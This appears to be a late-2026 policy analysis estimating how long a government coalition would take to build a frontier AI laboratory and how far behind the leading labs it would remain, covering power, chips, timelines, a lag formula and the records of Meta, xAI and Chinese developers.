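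Gas is faster than grid power for a developer that can get turbines and a permit. Cleanview concluded in June that grid power was faster, because grid-powered New Carlisle was the first site to reach a gigawatt, but New Carlisle started a year before gas-powered Colossus 2. American developers cannot always get the permit. Officials in New Mexico blocked a pipeline for one Stargate site, and a project in New Jersey has repeatedly failed to get permission for its engines.

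Europe has more expensive gas and stricter climate policies, so a coalition there would have more trouble copying the Memphis approach. It could still open a first building early by powering it with a few hundred megawatts of turbines or batteries, then move it to the grid. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for imported liquefied gas within ten months in 2022, when it had to replace Russian supplies. This shows how quickly a government can issue permits in an emergency, but the first terminal was an existing ship moored at a jetty, which is simpler to set up than a gigawatt data center.

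### The queue for chips

Chips arrive near the end of construction, but buyers have to order them long before. In May 2026 the British cloud company Nscale announced that it would install more than 66,000 Rubin chips at Sines for Microsoft, beginning in late 2027 (Chowdhry (2026), in *Nscale*). That is a wait of about 18 months for a company that already had a relationship with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts longer waits as projects grow. A small developer can rent what it needs, a larger one has to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and still larger projects require new data centers and chip factories.

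High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are especially scarce. AI processors need stacks of this memory beside them to supply data fast enough, and packaging is the step in which specialised factories join the two. Europe 2031 lists memory and packaging as bottlenecks, along with the Dutch lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make nearly all of the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory they would make in 2026.

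Suppliers serve large buyers first because those buyers commit to purchases years ahead. Google's $924 billion in purchase commitments and Anthropic's computing contracts give suppliers a reason to expand. A new laboratory would have no record of such commitments. It could pay in advance, which few governments like to do, or take over orders that companies such as Mistral have already placed. If South Korea joined, its memory makers could give the project some priority, although their American customers would object.

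The number of chips needed is within reach. Even the $500 billion budget in the earlier example would buy only 11 million H100 equivalents over four years, or nearly 3 million a year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the industry will sell about 33 million this year. The coalition would therefore need about 8 percent of annual output at this year's level, and a smaller share as production grows. But chip factories are running close to capacity, so for the first few years other buyers would have to receive fewer chips.

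Ordering chips early is also financially risky. A gigawatt of Rubin racks costs $26.8 billion and loses about a fifth of its value each year. If the chips arrived a year before the grid connection, the coalition would lose more than $5 billion before it could use them.

American companies design nearly all of these chips, and the US government can block their export, so every schedule here assumes that sales continue. Leicht considers securing those sales the hardest part of getting computing power. He thinks Nvidia would lobby for its new customer, and he wants the coalition to threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and possibly memory if Washington blocks the sale. He calls this a "highly risky bet". If the US banned exports before the chips were delivered, the coalition would have data centers without chips.

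### From agreement to a first model

Suppose the core coalition agrees on a project in January 2027. In the fast case, governments use an emergency procedure like the one for the EU's defence loans, choose a site that already has a grid connection, and order chips as soon as they have the money in July. Construction takes 16 months, as at New Carlisle, but the chips take 18 months to arrive. In the slow case, getting the money takes a year, choosing a site takes another year, and construction takes 42 months, as it does in Germany. Both cases allow six months for training, post-training and testing once the cluster is running.

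| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Money, legal form and leaders in place | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| Researchers start on rented chips | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Construction starts on an approved site | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| First large cluster, about 300 megawatts | January 2029 | July 2032 |
| First competitive model trained on it, if the methods are good enough | July 2029 | Early 2033 |

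The slow and fast cases are both unlikely. The slow case depends on the coalition picking one of the worst hosts, and the fast case depends on the project causing no lawsuits, resignations or elections. If money and permits take a year, and the project then takes the two to three years usual in France, Finland or Canada, the first cluster would open in 2030. The EU's gigafactories are planned at a similar pace, with more than three and a half years between announcement and opening.

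Leicht expects a first, rudimentary model within months of the first clusters coming online, a few months behind the frontier. If things go well, he thinks the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. If "launch" means the day the organisation has its money, the fast case just allows this, with the money arriving in July 2027 and the model deployed in July 2029. But that would be the first model trained on the new cluster, and Leicht expects the first model to be rudimentary. If he counts from the political agreement, the frontier model is due on the day the cluster opens.

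His estimate therefore depends on rented computing. His budget would rent about a million H100 equivalents for a year, which is more than enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP and a good deal of experimentation. Researchers who started in the autumn of 2027 could spend a year learning and train a serious model by early 2029 without owning any chips. Renting can be fast when the machines already exist. For example, Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, the same month the site passed 900 megawatts.

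A million H100 equivalents would be difficult to rent. That is more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1, and most machines of this kind belong to American companies with American customers. With a tenth of that capacity, the project could still train a model of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, but it would have little computing capacity left for the experiments needed to make the model good. A well-run project could take two years if it secures a large rental contract in its first months. Without one, four years from the political agreement is a more reasonable estimate, and the coalition would have to apply for grid connections and order chips before agreeing on who should run the laboratory.

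## How fast the frontier moves away

A coalition that agreed on a project in January 2027 would probably open its first large cluster in 2029 or 2030. By then the leading laboratories will have much more computing power and methods that get more capability out of each operation. Both advances move the frontier further away, but a follower that learns the better methods can also use them to copy anything the leaders have already done with less computing.

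### How fast computing and methods grow

OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025. Newer chips also do more with each watt, so its computing grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI's internal forecasts put its capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means going from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. Its computing will then grow about 3.5-fold a year if chips keep getting 40 percent more energy-efficient annually.

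Progress in methods is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually estimate how much capability has risen and credit methods with whatever the growth in training compute can't explain. They therefore need a single scale for capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

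score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the formula to all the results at once lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about a sixth of that next year.

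If this rate held for three years and the coalition knew the methods, then in late 2029 it could use about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to reproduce a late-2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the prices used earlier, that compute would cost less than a million dollars, so the coalition could easily reach the 2026 frontier eventually.

Kaplan gives methods a larger role than Ho and colleagues do. In his December 2026 post, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, so a model's training compute is now a much weaker guide to its abilities than its pretraining loss. Anthropic's disclosure about runs under 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this. If the size of its runs hardly grew while its models kept improving, methods must account for nearly all of the improvement. In that case, the sixfold estimate, which uses data up to late 2025, may be too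 low for 2026.

### A simple model of the lag

These rates determine a follower's lag. Suppose capability depends on effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader's computing grows by a factor of *c* each year and the efficiency of its methods grows by a factor of *a*, its effective computing grows by a factor of *a* × *c*.

The coalition has a share *f* of the leader's computing and learns new methods *d* years late, which makes its own methods worse by a factor of *a* to the power *d*. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of (1/*f*) × *a*^*d*. The lag is the time the leader took to build up that advantage:

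(a × c)^lag = (1/f) × a^d

lag = (ln(1/f) + d × ln a) ÷ (ln a + ln c)

If *a* = 6 and *c* = 3, a coalition that has a tenth of the leader's computing and learns methods half a year late has less effective computing than the leader by a factor of 10 × 6^0.5, or about 24. The leader's effective computing grows 18-fold a year, so the leader was at the coalition's current level about 1.1 years ago.

If the coalition's computing then stays fixed, each year its share shrinks by a factor of *c* and the lag grows by ln *c* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *c*), or about 0.4 years. If its computing grows as fast as the leader's, the lag stays constant.

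The model is only an illustration, but it helps show which inputs matter. OpenAI's record suggests that *c* is now closer to 4 than 3, so the table starts from 4 and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Lag | Added lag per year if the coalition's computing stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None (*f* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *a* = 6, *c* = 4) | 1.0 years | 0.44 years |
| Leader's computing grows threefold a year | 1.1 years | 0.38 years |
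| Leader's computing doubles each year | 1.3 years | 0.28 years |
| Coalition has 2 percent of the leader's computing | 1.5 years | 0.44 years |
| Coalition has half of the leader's computing | 0.5 years | 0.44 years |
| Coalition learns methods at once | 0.7 years | 0.44 years |
| Coalition learns methods two years late | 1.9 years | 0.44 years |
| Methods improve threefold a year | 1.1 years | 0.56 years |
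| Methods improve twentyfold a year | 0.9 years | 0.32 years |

The lag is shorter when the leader grows faster because the coalition has the same share of the leader's effective computing in those rows, and a faster-growing leader passed the coalition's level more recently. But keeping that share is harder when the leader grows faster. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so a coalition that had to quadruple its computing every year would need to roughly triple its spending every year, and no public budget grows that fast for long.

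A shorter lag in years can also come with a larger gap between the models. When methods improve twentyfold a year, the lag falls slightly, to 0.9 years, but the leader has 45 times as much effective computing instead of 24 times.

### How far behind each budget would leave a coalition

The three budgets discussed earlier would buy 0.46 million, 2.3 million and 11 million H100 equivalents. A leading laboratory had between 1 million and 3.5 million for research in late 2026. The table starts the laboratory at 2 million and adds three years of growth. It assumes that each project has all its chips running by the end of 2029 and learns new methods half a year after the laboratory does.

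| Budget over four years | Lag if the leader's computing doubles each year | Lag if it triples | Lag if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| $100 billion | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| $500 billion | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

In the middle column, the leader has 54 million H100 equivalents for research by then, and the projects have 1, 4 and 20 percent of that. The smallest project would match what the leaders could do around the end of 2027, and the largest would match what they could do in early 2029.

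Spending 25 times as much shortens the lag by only about a year. Each doubling of the coalition's computing power shortens it by three months, whatever its starting size. Doubling the $100 billion project's computing power would cost another $60 billion. Learning the leaders' methods half a year sooner would shorten the lag by almost four months, which supports Leicht's view that a project should pay very high salaries to people who have worked at a leading laboratory.

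The table probably understates how far behind the smallest project would be. With 300 technical employees and little computing for experiments, it would take longer than the others to get new methods working. If it needed a year and a half, it would be 2.6 years behind in the middle column. All three projects would buy some of their chips after 2026 and get more for their money, but two years of cheaper chips would shorten the lag by only about two months.

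If a coalition rented enough chips to match the leader's final run for a single model, *f* would be 1 for that run, and the formula would give a lag of three or four months. This result holds only if the coalition knows the leader's methods.

### Whether methods will keep spreading

Until recently, the leading laboratories learnt from one another within months. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so these companies were at most about four months apart. But they all had their own large clusters and research teams, and could have found many of the same methods independently.

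Reasoning models show how hard it is to determine *d*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that this acceleration was OpenAI's. The slope of Anthropic's trend doubled only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic needed about a year to get the full benefit of an approach that everyone knew OpenAI was using.

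Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the other hand, nearly matched o1 in February 2025, five months after OpenAI previewed it. Even one of the best laboratories seems to need months to copy the basic idea and about a year to exploit it fully. A new organisation would probably need at least a year, which makes the lag in the first table 1.3 years.

Laboratories have also become more careful about what they reveal. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a group that evaluates AI models, study how fast its research was going, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to keep its secrets from helping competitors move faster. OpenAI hesitated before publishing even its pretraining losses because they show competitors where it stands, its chief scientist writes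 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A loss curve does little to help a follower anyway, because it doesn't show how to reach the same loss.

Published model designs and datasets give a rough measure of what a follower could do with public knowledge alone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, public methods improved by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

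That is far below the sixfold estimate for the frontier, though the comparison is unfair in some ways because the experiments went up to only 10^19 FLOP and left out reinforcement learning. Still, they suggest that the most valuable part of a laboratory's knowledge is how it collects and filters data, and a recruit can't take a dataset to a new employer as easily as an idea.

If nothing new leaks out, and the coalition's methods improve only 1.9-fold a year while the leader's improve sixfold, the coalition would fall another four months behind each year even with computing that grew as fast as the leader's. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives the same result for a coalition that does its own research with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the computing. If the coalition's computing also stayed fixed, the lag would grow by more than nine months a year.

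Complete secrecy is unlikely while researchers change jobs and some developers publish their models. Distillation also passes on some of a method's results without revealing the method. A realistic case is somewhere between complete secrecy and a steady half-year delay.

#### Methods that only work at scale

The formula also assumes that a new method helps everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the biggest gains depend on scale. Developers with the most computing power have seen efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while small developers' gains were much closer to what better hardware gave them. A follower with less computing power would get less out of the same methods and might never discover the ones that look useless in small tests.

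Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly between those points, the leader's efficiency gain is 1.3 times that of a follower with a tenth of its computing power, which adds about one month to the follower's lag. Ten such methods would add most of a year.

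*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains until a developer has the computing to use them. Capability would then grow only as fast as computing. If computing grew fourfold a year (*c* = 4), a coalition with a tenth of the leader's computing would be 1.7 years behind, no matter how quickly it learnt. Anthropic's experience is evidence against this case. Its models improved a great deal in 2026 without runs much larger than those of 2025, and a coalition would have the resources for final runs of that size. Having less computing would hurt the coalition more in searching for new methods than in using known ones.

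### When AI does the research

METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the estimate is 1.9 times the old pace (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

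These numbers imply very fast progress in methods. At *a* = 6 and *c* = 4, effective computing grows 24-fold a year. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective computing, and computing still grows at the same rate, then methods now improve about twentyfold a year if the index is rising 1.4 times as fast as before, and about a hundredfold if it is rising 1.9 times as fast. A hundredfold is hard to believe as a lasting rate. The index may not follow effective computing that closely, and most of its tasks have clear right answers, which makes them easier to train for.

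METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent after accounting for the growth in research computing. The share would be even smaller if nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic.

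If coding agents cause most of the speedup, a coalition could share in it by paying for good agents, but agents alone would not be enough if research computing causes most of it.

At present, renting agents would put the coalition only slightly behind the leaders. 凤凰网 reports index scores of 175.8 and 181.8 for Anthropic's unreleased models of August and September. Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model, scores 179.4, so it is about as good as what Anthropic had in-house two or three months earlier. The bigger danger is losing access, as everybody did in June, or being refused it because the coalition is a competitor.

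Without good AI agents, a coalition could fall steadily further behind. Suppose AI raises the leader's algorithmic gains to twentyfold a year while the coalition's gains stay at sixfold, and the leader's extra methods don't spread to the coalition. The coalition's lag then grows by more than three months a year, even if it keeps its share of computing power. The lag would grow even faster if each new model further sped up the leader's research.

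METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. Forecasters have already underestimated the acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

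#### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the sample, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

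*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or about seven times as fast. This means the geometric mean probability that the models assigned to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and by about 17 percent a year in the second.

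The reason for the change is unclear. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on one axis, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up when it released a model in March 2026 that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the fast rate will not last.

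The measurement may also exaggerate the change. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR's range for the speedup is 4 to 10 times. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index sped up much less.

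Anthropic measures loss differently from OpenAI, and its losses changed less. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November the best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of 0.043 a year, which is about double the earlier rate. That doubling is close to what METR found by other means, and looks like a better guide to the frontier's speed than OpenAI's factor of seven.

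gw's explanation would be mildly encouraging for a follower, because it means that a laboratory with enough computing power and the right people can neglect pretraining for two years and recover within months. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI could help bring a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027. A coalition would not yet have its first cluster by then.

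### What could slow the leaders

The world does not produce enough chips for leading laboratories to quadruple their computing indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's stock triples, their share will reach 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the world's stock.

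To keep up fourfold growth beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect growth in computing power to stop suddenly, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years. But a value of 2 or 3 for *c* is more plausible for the early 2030s than 4. At 2, a coalition with fixed computing power would fall a little over three months further behind each year, instead of more than five.

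The leading AI companies could run short of money before they run short of chips. Amazon, Google and Meta already spend more cash than they take in, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors to expand. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5 percent, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cited worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. If the fall made new contracts harder to finance, a coalition with public money could get chips sooner and at lower prices, although existing multi-year contracts would remain in force.

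Local opposition is growing too. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Each vote affects a single town, and developers can often build elsewhere, so the votes will probably delay construction and raise costs. European and Canadian towns might object just as strongly to a coalition's data center.

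Slower growth in computing could also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that limits on energy or chips would have this effect if the main algorithmic gains depend on scale. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 2, a coalition with a tenth of the leader's computing would be 1.6 years behind, longer than before, but the gap in effective computing would shrink from a factor of 24 to a factor of 17.

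#### Proposals to pace development

The leaders might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the whole field will agree to this. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He also suggested that laboratories wait some days before using a newly trained model in their own research.

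A six-week delay would help a follower about as much as buying 40 percent more computing if the leader made no progress in that time, but it probably would make some. Kaplan objects to limits on pretraining loss partly because laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train. Anthropic's delay covers one stage of one model, so it could have almost no effect on the frontier.

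Dean and Larsen's proposal would do more. Laboratories would move computing out of research that improves capabilities and let auditors check that they had done so. In their example, this research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a laboratory's computing, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. If a coalition stayed outside the agreement, its research computing would more than triple relative to the leader's, which would shorten its lag by about five months according to the formula.

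A firm ceiling on capability would help a follower most. A coalition behind by a factor of 24 could reach the ceiling in less than two years without buying more chips, as long as methods kept improving sixfold a year and the coalition kept getting access to them. For the same reason, the leaders would be reluctant to accept a ceiling that followers could ignore. backslashN argues that Anthropic's low training totals are bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. A coalition of governments building a frontier laboratory would therefore come under pressure to sign any agreement the leaders made, and would then have to stop at the same limits.

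None of these proposals was binding in early December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about what to measure. A coalition planning for 2029 should not count on a pause, and should assume that the leading developers' computing power will grow two- to fourfold a year and that methods will improve at least sixfold.

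## What happened to other well-funded challengers

Several developers have tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and their records can be used to test the formula for a follower's lag. Four started in 2023: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. xAI soon had far more computing power than the other three, but this explains less of how the four fared afterward than one might expect.

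### Meta and xAI

Meta was close to the frontier before it fell behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, the first open model (one whose weights anybody can download) to approach the frontier. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Then Llama 4 failed badly in April 2025. According to one account quoted in Futurism's *Missing Spark*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

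Zuckerberg started again with new people. According to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here and it's closed source*, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. It spent billions more to staff and equip a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). At the end of 2025 the unit had about a million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic. Meta as a whole planned to bring 7 gigawatts of computing online in 2026 and to have 14 by 2027, according to a Reuters report quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Meta on the Offense*. Leicht's project would have 5 to 6 gigawatts after four years.

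At first the money seemed to work. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ranked it fourth on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Epoch AI gives it a score of 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released slightly better models on 5 February, so Meta was about two months behind. By early September, only two Claude models scored higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on the Intelligence Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

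Meta's position looked much worse after the tests changed. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of the index in which 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Meta's newer Muse Wonder scored 44 on it (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), while Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

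Meta has a more powerful version of Muse Wonder, called Muse Wonder Full, which had the best result on one of the index's nine tests. Fable 5.2 also costs almost four times as much to run per task as Muse Wonder. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at less than a fifth of Muse Wonder's cost, so the amount of computing each model uses to answer doesn't fully explain the gap.

xAI caught up quickly and then had trouble staying there. In July 2025, about two years after it started, it released Grok 4. On Epoch AI's index Grok 4 scores 147.4, almost the same as OpenAI's o3, so a new company with enough money and chips had roughly reached the frontier. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which it labels speculative, are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If they are even roughly right, xAI used several times as much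 computing for a weaker model.

In August 2026, Grok 4.6 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the best models, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Elon Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". By late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new Intelligence Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 points. In November, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

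Two richer companies have had similar trouble. Google has more than twice as much AI computing as OpenAI and about four times as much as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI figures cited by PodRocket. Yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that fewer than 1 percent of respondents in an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding, and that several Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Claude Fable 5 about six months later.

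None of these companies was short of chips or money. xAI's weakness seems to have been its methods, if the estimates for Grok 4 are right. Meta lost a year to reorganising, and Leicht thinks internal quarrels still hold it back. Both may also lack the customers whose feedback would be most useful for training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Meta has billions of users, but their chats on social media are less useful for teaching a model to program than feedback from professional programmers.

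### Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have had much less money than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Private investors put $286 billion into American AI that year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures cited in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state-directed funding.

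Despite this, their models from late 2025 and early 2026 were only slightly weaker than the best American models of the previous summer. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and training estimates, which are more reliable for the open-weight models because their sizes are public.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
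| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5. It trained later, and if methods improve sixfold a year, five and a half months of progress would account for a factor of a little over two. GPT-5's higher score explains part of the remaining factor of about five.

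Moonshot has since made much larger models. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in December.

#### How far behind they are

Raschka has the most recent measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January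 2025.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if the difference could be statistical noise. If the open model must score higher, the average is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

Models can lag further in individual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and one of about 7 months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

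| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4–6 months |

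Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and followers appear to do it more. The gap also widened when Artificial Analysis changed its index. The gap between open and closed models was 3 points on the old version, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on a test of computer work in a terminal, but it solved 34 percent of a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

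Three months is therefore an optimistic estimate of the lag, and six or seven months better reflects how Chinese models perform on unfamiliar work. Both estimates are based on public models, so they exclude any that American laboratories have not released.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are probably further behind than Moonshot. On the October index, the best DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 32, below Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claims its new Qwen4-Max rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba has not released the model's weights.

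#### What a few million dollars paid for

Some people conclude from Chinese models that a coalition could reach the frontier very cheaply. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. This figure is plausible. By the same method, Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation and cost $8 million to $12 million.

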